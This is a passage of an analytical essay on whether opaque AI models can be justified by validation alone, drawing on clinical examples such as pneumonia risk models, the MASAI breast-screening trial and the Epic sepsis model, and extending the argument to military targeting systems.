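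The researchers saw this mistaken rule in the readable program and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, though London, like many others who retell the story, says that the neural network made the mistake. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had more aggressive treatment and so have looked safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

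An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the problem. Suppose that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, but only 8 per cent of those with asthma, because they are treated in intensive care. At home, 20 per cent of the asthmatics would die. The model predicts 8 per cent for asthmatics, which matches the death rate in records held back from training, because those patients also went to intensive care. The model therefore passes the test, but if a hospital relied on its prediction and sent asthmatics home, 20 per cent of them would die.

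Caruana argues that accuracy on test data is not enough to make a model safe to use. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined an excellent model, trained on a million patients and with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

London drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his view, the model had correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. That is a causal question, and a readable model trained on the same records can't answer it either. London would have researchers work out which decisions the data can support, validate the model for those decisions, and bar its use for any others.

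London is right about where the error lay, but his remedy depends on somebody noticing that the two questions are different. In this case the researchers noticed because they could read a rule in the model. A prospective trial would also have revealed the difference, but only through the deaths of asthmatics whom doctors had sent home. Reading the model also has limits, since the rule looked wrong only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might have missed a strange rule about something less familiar.

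### Whether readable models are less accurate

London's argument matters in practice only if the opaque model is more accurate. Many researchers have assumed it is. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described an inherent tension between a model's performance and how well people can explain it.

In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with a type of model that is both flexible and readable, called a GA2M. It calculates risk by adding up separate terms:

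$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* records whether the patient died, and *g* converts the predicted probability into a score that can be added up. Each *f* with one subscript is a curve showing how the score changes with one fact, such as age. Each *f* with two subscripts covers a pair of facts and can be drawn as a heat map. A doctor can look at every curve and delete or redraw any that seems dangerous.

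The team trained several kinds of model on 9,847 patients, with 46 facts about each, and tested them on another 4,352.

| Model | Readable | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 |
| GAM (single facts only) | Yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M (with pairs of facts) | Yes | 0.857 |

The differences are small, but the readable GA2M ranked first. The comparison did not include a neural network, but in the 1990s the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. The new model again showed the asthma effect, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

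The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off a myth. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise her case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, simple models can generally do as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful facts about each patient. Simple models may even end up more accurate, because engineers who can interpret the results process the data better the next time. She would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match them.

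Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply with a mathematical argument. Let *F* be the set of all models that could do a task, *I* the readable ones among them, and *A* a model's accuracy. Since every readable model is also a member of *F*,

$$\max_{f \in I} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

Requiring a readable model can therefore never raise the best accuracy available, and may lower it. This does little to weaken Rudin's position, because the best readable model may be as accurate as the best model of any kind. The inequality also compares the best models that could exist, whereas a hospital has to choose among models that engineers have managed to train on limited data.

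Developers therefore need to measure, for each task, whether an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one. Rudin's case is strongest for targeting models that score people from records, which use data much like Caruana's, a set of facts about each person. Object detectors work on pixels, where neural networks usually do best, although Rudin cites studies in which researchers made image models more readable with little loss of accuracy. Anyone who wants to use an opaque model to nominate people as targets should first have to show that a readable one does worse.

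### Whether accuracy leads to better care

A more accurate model may still produce worse care, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues point out that doctors may not. Psychologists have found that people often stop following an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes, although they would do better to keep following it. This aversion is most common among experts in the subject and among users who find the algorithm opaque.

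Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly. An opaque model is right in 92 per cent of cases, but doctors follow it only 40 per cent of the time. A readable model is right in 88 per cent, and doctors follow it 80 per cent of the time. If their choice to follow a model has nothing to do with whether it is right in that case, the overall results are:

$$\text{opaque: } 0.4 \times 92 + 0.6 \times 80 = 84.8 \text{ per cent}$$

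$$\text{readable: } 0.8 \times 88 + 0.2 \times 80 = 86.4 \text{ per cent}$$

Patients do better with the less accurate model. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always putting accuracy first may also be a lethal prejudice. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque models altogether.

London's conditions already partly answer this objection. A prospective trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the model, so it would show whether doctors were ignoring good advice. The objection does mean that a model's benefit to patients can't be inferred from its accuracy, so the trial is indispensable.

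Adding an explanation to an opaque model may not solve the problem. A common method colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Holm (2023) notes in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that the colours show where the important areas are but not what about them mattered, and that doctors are likely to assume it was whatever they themselves find important. The 2026 review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* finds that explanations of this kind may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. People can also trust a model too much and carry its errors into their decisions.

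The public may tolerate opacity more in medicine than in other settings. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favour explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. This is limited evidence, but it counts against assuming that people who accept an opaque diagnosis would accept opacity elsewhere.

### Whether doctors need to know the reasons

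In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) disputes the comparison with lithium. Doctors know why they are prescribing lithium, even though they don't know how it steadies mood. They know that the patient has unstable moods, what sort of people took part in the trials, and how many of them improved. They might decide against lithium for a patient very unlike those people. An opaque model may supply a probability of success when it recommends a treatment, but the doctor can't tell which facts about the patient produced the recommendation.

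Chan thinks patients are owed those reasons. An explanation can help someone accept an upsetting diagnosis, choose between treatments, and keep taking a drug despite its side effects. He therefore permits opaque models in only two situations. One is when the patient's state is so desperate that there is little to lose, and the patient consents. The other is what he calls "co-pilot" use, in which the doctor can independently confirm that the model's suggestion is right, as a writer does with a spellchecker.

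A defender of opaque models could say that doctors can always look up the trials of any treatment the model recommends. Chan answers that this is co-pilot use, which he already allows. Much of the appeal of opaque models is that they might find treatments that have never been trialled for the patient's illness, so the doctor would have no such trials to look up.

Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus, are not persuaded. They argue that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, just as Chan's doctor does with a lithium trial. They add that, by one estimate, up to two thirds of patients already receive no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They also argue that doctors who have no other evidence about a recommendation could not assess an explanation of it.

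Comparing a patient with the training data helps when, for example, the patient is of an unusual age. It would not have helped in the pneumonia case, because the records included asthmatics. A doctor who checked would have found similar patients and felt reassured. The doctor needed to know how the model used the patient's asthma, which is the kind of information that Chan says is missing.

Holm takes a position between the Validation View, on which proper testing is enough to justify using a model's output, and the Explanation View, on which clinicians must also be able to understand why the model produced it. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which a model recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is usually right, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, so the two of them can't properly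 deliberate about it. Holm concludes that validation doesn't seem to be enough for decisions that doctor and patient share, though it may sometimes be enough for other decisions.

The patient's consent was part of what justified prescribing lithium, and a target gives no consent. Those who want to use opaque targeting models might use this reasoning to argue that they need no explanation, but that would follow only because the target has no say in the decision.

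### The defence from reliability

Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) gives a more general philosophical defence of opaque models. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people who read a thermometer could not explain how it works, yet they are justified in believing the temperature it shows. Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency is not always necessary, since people cannot follow long computations step by step anyway. Users do need good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma accept that opaque algorithms require indicators of reliability designed for them.

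They also argue that reliability can justify believing a model's output but not, by itself, acting on it. A reliable finding that a patient has cancer doesn't settle whether to operate, since the patient may be too frail or may refuse. Similarly, a reliable finding that a truck carries missiles doesn't settle whether a strike would be lawful while the truck is parked beside a clinic.

Blackman and Veerapen set a similar limit. They find no argument showing that explanation is necessary when a clinician weighs the model's output with everything else known about the patient, but they find a compelling case against opaque systems that decide alone. Their defence would therefore not cover a weapon that selects its own target in the last seconds of flight.

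Reliability also depends on conditions. A thermometer that is accurate in a kitchen may be useless in a furnace, but its maker knows how it works and so can say at what temperature it will fail. Testers have to find the limits of an opaque model by trial and error.

### Opaque treatments and opaque judgements

A drug trial tests one intervention given many times, so each result is evidence about the same drug the next patient will take. A doctor decides who should take it and can explain why. A diagnostic model replaces part of that decision. It produces a new diagnosis for each case, and a trial shows only how often its diagnoses were right in the cases included.

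A model's overall accuracy is an average over different kinds of case:

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where *w* is the share of cases of kind *k* and *a* is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model is right in 99 per cent of routine scans, which make up nine tenths of the test, and in 59 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. At a hospital where half the scans are of the difficult kind, it falls to 79 per cent. If nobody knows what makes a scan difficult for the model, a doctor there can't tell which figure applies to the patient in the next room.

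Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, argues that a model's success across a population doesn't establish that it will succeed for a particular patient, and that this gap becomes serious when nobody understands the algorithm. Taken alone, that argument would also count against lithium, because drug trial results are averages too and doctors cannot tell in advance which patients will relapse on it.

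Lithium stays the same from patient to patient, and doctors know a good deal about how patients differ, for instance in how fast their kidneys clear the drug. But a diagnostic model's judgement can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. London grants that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter how much weight a network gives to other features. Stier mentions image classifiers that mistook a squirrel for a sea lion and a dragonfly for a manhole cover. This unpredictability also weakens London's comparison between models and clinicians. Doctors can't fully explain their judgements either, but their colleagues can roughly predict which mistakes a tired or inexperienced doctor is likely to make.

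Stier's other argument is that a drug's mechanism stays constant even if nobody knows what it is, while some models change over time. These adaptive models keep learning after approval, so the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the trial. Developers can avoid this by locking a model, but Stier replies that even a locked model may draw on new databases and may process new types of data differently. A regulator could also require fixed data sources, so the argument is more a reason for strict rules than an objection to every opaque model.

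Blackman and Veerapen also discuss the objection that the results of drug trials usually hold outside the trial, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. They respond that such failures come from poor training data, that people can detect the weakness by examining how developers built the model, and that readable models can fail in a new hospital too. Even if all of that is true, the parallel with lithium still fails, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic model would be wise to test it on its own patients, whereas pharmacists don't have to test lithium again for each new hospital that orders it.

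In a military strike, the missile corresponds to the treatment, and engineers know exactly how it works. The opaque part is the judgement about what or whom to hit. A targeting model is therefore much more like a diagnostic model than like lithium, so its defenders have to rely on London's claims about judgement and the conditions he set for trusting it.

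## Check how opaque diagnostic AI has fared in trials and in hospitals

Diagnostic AI has passed at least one demanding trial. In Sweden, radiologists who screened for breast cancer with an AI system found more cancers than those who worked without it, and they did much less reading. So validation can be enough to justify using a model whose scores nobody can explain. But the result covers only the setting and software version that the investigators tested. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model for predicting sepsis that did much worse when independent researchers checked it on their own patients.

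### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The system also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

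Between April 2021 and December 2022 the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a good ground truth because it doesn't depend on what the radiologists or the AI made of the scan. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

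| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. AI support narrowly met this standard, as the rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.41).

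The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Combined with the interval-cancer rates, it implies that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all of the extra 1.4 would soon have caused symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much, but they fell by only 0.2. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing, and some might never have caused harm. Researchers would need longer follow-up to find out how many.

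Even so, MASAI comes close to the kind of trial that London asked for. It also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. These results count as evidence whether or not anyone can explain the risk scores. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it gives little evidence about what would happen if a clinic removed the radiologists. It was also the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results at the time, so there is little trial evidence even in this well-studied field.

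### Simulated patients

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, has produced more striking results, but in a weaker kind of test. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of medical experts to choose what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's researchers gave it 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 83 per cent of them correctly. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

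No doctor took part in MAI-DxO's decisions, and no real patient depended on them, because all the cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the researchers compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and that the scores don't measure whether it would improve patients' health. Doctors also chose the journal cases because they were hard to diagnose, so we can't tell from them how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one.

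Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. MAI-DxO's large lead on simulated cases is a good reason to run a trial, much as the curled tails seen in mice were a good reason to test meperidine.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to die the longer treatment is delayed. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that uses those records to regularly recalculate each patient's sepsis risk score. The model alerts staff when the score passes a threshold, and they decide what to do.

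Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported and not much better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that researchers elsewhere obtained AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

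Part of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and isn't the one that matters to patients.

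The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging these patients, even though the alert comes too late to help.

This first version was a form of logistic regression, the same readable type of model that the pneumonia researchers chose over their neural networks. Epic kept it proprietary, but it wasn't opaque in the way a neural network is. Its failure is therefore a reason to be wary of relying on a developer's own tests, but it isn't evidence on whether opaque models transfer worse than readable ones. Readable models do have a modest advantage here, because anyone who could read the list of predictors had a chance to notice the antibiotics.

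Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which makes it much harder to follow, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version outperformed the original at every site, and this time the results were broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

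| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis patients if it had used Emory's threshold. The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At every site, at least 74 per cent of the patients the model flagged at that site's threshold did not have sepsis.

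The researchers did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They also collected their data after it had gone live, and they counted a patient as septic partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model's prediction appear correct.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this by shadow running, which means running a model alongside the people doing the task and recording its outputs without acting on them. For about five and a half months, the second version scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition,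 although the patients and scores were the same each time. The AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The model was therefore less useful when a warning would have told doctors something new.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of the model in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

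### Why hospitals have to repeat the test

Several researchers who study clinical prediction models think a single approval, as for a drug, isn't enough for AI. The statistician Ben Van Calster and his colleagues titled a 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Wong and colleagues want each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients before relying on it, and they note that hospitals commonly install such tools without such testing.

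They argue that human bodies vary less between hospitals than a model's input does, because the input also depends on how each hospital operates. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. The difference may depend as much on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood as on the patients. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and worse at large referral centres, where cases are more complex.

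Hospitals also change over time. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives three examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people with different illnesses may move into a poor district. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, and people who would otherwise not have seen a doctor about it may come in to be checked. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance week by week and found no decline, but they followed only one model in one hospital group for less than six months.

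Repeated local testing is harder for small hospitals. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them during the study. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 60 per cent could be off by nearly ten percentage points in either direction by chance. A small hospital may have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals, and someone then has to judge which hospitals are similar.

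### When the model changes

Engineers can respond to a shift by retraining the model on newer data, but this creates a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. It occurs when even experts can't tell, by inspecting a model, why the current version gives a different output than the previous version did for the same input.

Suppose a doctor sees two patients a month apart with the same symptoms and history, and the model gives them different diagnoses because engineers updated it in between. The doctor can't tell whether the new diagnosis is an improvement. A doctor who works at two hospitals could run into the same problem in a single day if each hospital has retrained its copy of the model on local records.

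An obvious solution is to test every new version and release it only if it is more accurate. Hatherley thinks that such tests are essential but not enough. People learn from experience when to trust a model and when to overrule it, and an update can make that experience misleading. He cites work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues from 2019, which showed that people's joint performance with a model can drop sharply after an update and recover only as they get used to the new version. Bansal's team proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

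$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

For example, suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the new one in 93. The new version corrects nine of the old one's ten mistakes but gets six cases wrong that the old one got right. It is still right in 84 of those 90 cases, so its compatibility score is 93 per cent. It is more accurate overall, but six of its seven mistakes are in cases where doctors had good reason to trust the model. Developers can train a new version to score higher on compatibility, but they usually have to give up some of the gain in accuracy. They also need a reliable ground truth to calculate the score, and doctors have no agreed test for sepsis.

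Hatherley defends holding models to a stricter standard than doctors, who also change their minds and follow clinical guidelines that change for reasons they may not know. A doctor can explain a change of opinion when a colleague asks. A small update can also alter a model's outputs drastically, and a widely used model affects far more patients than one doctor does. He concludes that readable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings until better remedies exist.

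That conclusion is plausible where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. Where it is much less accurate, a hospital could instead update the opaque model rarely and run each new version silently beside the old one, so that staff can see where the two disagree before they rely on the new version. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study did the reverse and kept the original sepsis model silently scoring patients after its replacement took over.

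Trials are slow compared with software updates. The MASAI investigators enrolled their last participants in December 2022 and published the interval-cancer result in January 2026, partly because they had to wait two years for missed cancers to appear. A clinic that buys the same product today may well get a newer version, and would have to decide how much of the trial still applies.

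## State the argument for a targeting model

We can adapt London's argument about diagnosis to targeting almost line by line. The strongest version is that if an opaque model makes fewer wrongful identifications than the people it assists, refusing to use it because we can't explain how it works leads to more civilian deaths.

### The premises

A wrongful identification here means labelling a civilian, or a civilian object, as a lawful target.

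1. Armed forces' knowledge of possible targets is patchy. Intelligence is incomplete and goes out of date, and plausible theories about what an enemy position looks like often turn out to be wrong.
2. Where knowledge is patchy, measured results are often a better guide than an account of how an analyst or a model reached a conclusion.
3. Soldiers' and analysts' own judgement is opaque. They can't fully explain how they recognise a threat, and two of them may disagree about the same video.
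4. Wrongful identifications kill civilians.
5. Being able to follow a model's route to its output may bring no benefit that makes up for extra wrongful identifications.
6. A force that turns down the more accurate model only because nobody can explain its outputs therefore accepts civilian deaths that it could have avoided.

The last line corresponds to London's "lethal prejudice", and like his conclusion it rules out only a blanket refusal. Some campaigners come close to such a refusal. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal requirement of explicability in autonomous weapons, which would prohibit some kinds of system outright.

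The condition about "fewer" wrongful identifications needs care. A model that never flagged anything would make none at all, so the comparison has to assume that the model finds about as many real targets as people do. It also has to concern totals and not only rates. If a force identifies *n* targets and a share *e* of them is wrong, the number of wrongful identifications is

$$W = n \times e$$

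Suppose analysts identify 50 targets and get 10 per cent of them wrong, or five targets. With a model, they identify 500 and get 4 per cent wrong, or 20 targets. The model is more accurate, but the list now includes four times as many civilians or civilian objects.

A lower error rate may not reduce the total number of errors if the model also produces many more targets. *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, reports that Israeli officials credited a system called Habsora with raising the number of available targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. That is more than 700 times as many targets, so the error rate would have to be more than 700 times lower to keep the total number of errors from rising. Commanders need not strike every target on a list, though. The argument is safest when the number of strikes is fixed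 and the model changes only which targets the force hits.

### Authors who come close

No published author seems to have applied the drug analogy to weapons. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) repeats the argument that if we accept drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained, we can accept AI that is reliable but unexplained. Nothing in that argument limits it to medical AI, so a military version is easy to write, though this doesn't show that the military version is sound.

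*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives a reason for caution about London's comparison. It lists three properties that London finds in both drug development and machine learning: reliance on associations, little use of theory, and opacity. Medical researchers learned from experience that randomised trials control the resulting risks in medicine, and the three properties alone don't imply that trials will work.

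Ratti and Zuchowski therefore call the analogy "generative", meaning that it supplies a research strategy instead of a prediction. Their example is the physicist George Gamow's work in the 1950s, which treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to be broken. The comparison gave biologists coding schemes to test, but it didn't show which scheme was right. On this reading, comparing a targeting model with lithium gives us a reason to test the model as thoroughly as a drug, but only the results of those tests could justify using it.

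Heller (2023), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, reaches the military conclusion without mentioning drugs. He complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and never panics. Decades of psychological research show that real soldiers fall far short of this ideal. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. This forecast gives a reason to expect that the condition in the argument will one day hold, but it is not evidence that any particular model meets it now.

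### Human judgement is opaque too

The third premise has the best support. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When explaining their choice, none mentioned the words. They said they liked the box or their mother used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly handed them the wrong picture. Only a quarter noticed the switch. The rest readily explained why they preferred the woman they had not chosen.

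Kovite, a lawyer in the US Army reserve and an adviser to the American Red Cross, thinks the same thing happens in combat. In 2011 US soldiers in Afghanistan saw what looked like armed men building a fighting position and called in an air attack. The "men" were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had been attacked there every day for a week, which probably made them quicker to see a threat. In 2015 a US gunship struck a hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a crew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people must be hostile.

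These cases show that people make terrible mistakes for reasons they can't see, but not that a model would have done better. Kovite predicts that a well-designed algorithm would have weighed a longer history of attacks and noticed other clues, but nobody tested one on either scene. Her conclusion also differs from the argument's. She wants AI that can explain itself because she thinks its explanations could be more accurate than ours, so she would accept the argument's third premise but reject its fifth.

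### Predictability instead of explanation

The philosopher Nathan Wood defends the fifth premise in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that the people who use a weapon need to be able to predict what it will do, whereas explanations mainly help the engineers who design it or investigate its faults. Many older autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on the kind of radio signals that radar stations emit. A soldier who knows when it will work and when it won't can use it responsibly without being able to explain its circuits.

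Wood then considers how much an explanation could add under different levels of human control. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. Explanations before launch wouldn't help much either, because nobody can know how each object will be angled or lit when the weapon encounters it. A full list of factors that might affect the weapon's output would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit the factor that mattered.

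Explanations look more useful where a person supervises the weapon and can override it, or has to approve each strike, but Wood still sees several dangers. The explanation may be misleading, and he cites Rudin's example of an image model whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost the same. Operators may not have time in battle to read a fuller explanation. Commanders may also give operators less training because they assume that anyone can operate a system that provides explanations.

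Wood's main historical example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood points out that Aegis wasn't inherently opaque. He blames the crew's overconfidence in the system, a poor interface, and bad communication between units. An explanation might not have corrected any of these.

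This is a good argument against relying on explanations during a battle. It gives less reason to be indifferent to opacity in general, because Wood wants engineers to build in explanations wherever they can. He also assumes that developers act in good faith and set their systems to avoid wrongful identifications, even if that means missing more real targets. A force that chose a lower threshold could get many more wrongful identifications from the same model.

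Predictability is also hard to establish from a single test score. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood observes that a rifle may jam far more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, and that a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. He concludes that we should ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task and a given user. On his own view, a claim that a system passed its tests is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the user.

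### Handlers and their judgement

Wood proposes familiarity as an alternative to explanation. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including the kind that means Buddy has found food and the kind that means he wants to roll in something disgusting. A stranger would see only a dog sniffing, and a written guide wouldn't help much. Military dog handlers can't inspect a dog's mind, but they learn when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks they often predict this better than an animal psychologist could.

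Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on this to propose that people act as "handlers" of opaque systems. Handlers would take part in training the system, try to trick or break it, decide in the field whether to let it attack, and help technicians repair it afterwards. They would also bear responsibility for what it does. Wood separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A system may reliably find and hit vehicles without taking account of the civilians next to them, so its handler has to do that.

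The Soviet anti-tank dogs are an awkward precedent because their trainers presumably knew them well, yet did not foresee that they would run toward the smell of diesel. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and he expects a good handler to treat unfamiliar surroundings as a warning. He also admits that the comparison with animals has limits, because a fault in a networked model can appear in many weapons at once, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs.

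Scale is another difficulty. A small unit could get to know the model in its own drones if engineers didn't update it too often. But Maven has more than 100,000 users, and it is hard to see how they could take part in training a system whose language model is about to change.

A second paper from July 2026 is more restrictive. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that commanders should by default not deploy an opaque system. They make an exception where the system clearly improves results or saves effort, but even then they advise commanders to consider using one only when their own judgement would otherwise run out. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores.

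Wood and Rebera give the example of a commander who is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. If she has no simpler system and no colleague with time to spare, she may delegate part of the work to an opaque system. For instance, she might let it intercept incoming missiles and drones while she makes other decisions herself. If she knows little about how the system behaves, she should restrict where and for how long it operates, and if she lacks even a minimal understanding of it, she shouldn't deploy it. Wood and Rebera add that a commander who ends the day with plenty of unused capacity for judgement has delegated too much.

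This partly reverses London's burden of proof, because Wood and Rebera ask the commander to show that she needs the opaque system. Their rule also brings in the system just as she is becoming too tired to notice its mistakes, so she would have to set its limits well in advance. Since nobody can measure how much judgement a person has left, the rule depends on commanders being honest with themselves under pressure.

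### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks a more basic question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026): are good test results enough if nobody knows how the model reached its answers? It may have been right for the wrong reasons, and the same method may later produce disastrous errors. The asthma rule in the pneumonia records, for example, was accurate only while patients received the hospitals' usual care. A targeting model that recognised missile launchers by their tyre tracks might pass every test and then flag a farm with similar tracks.

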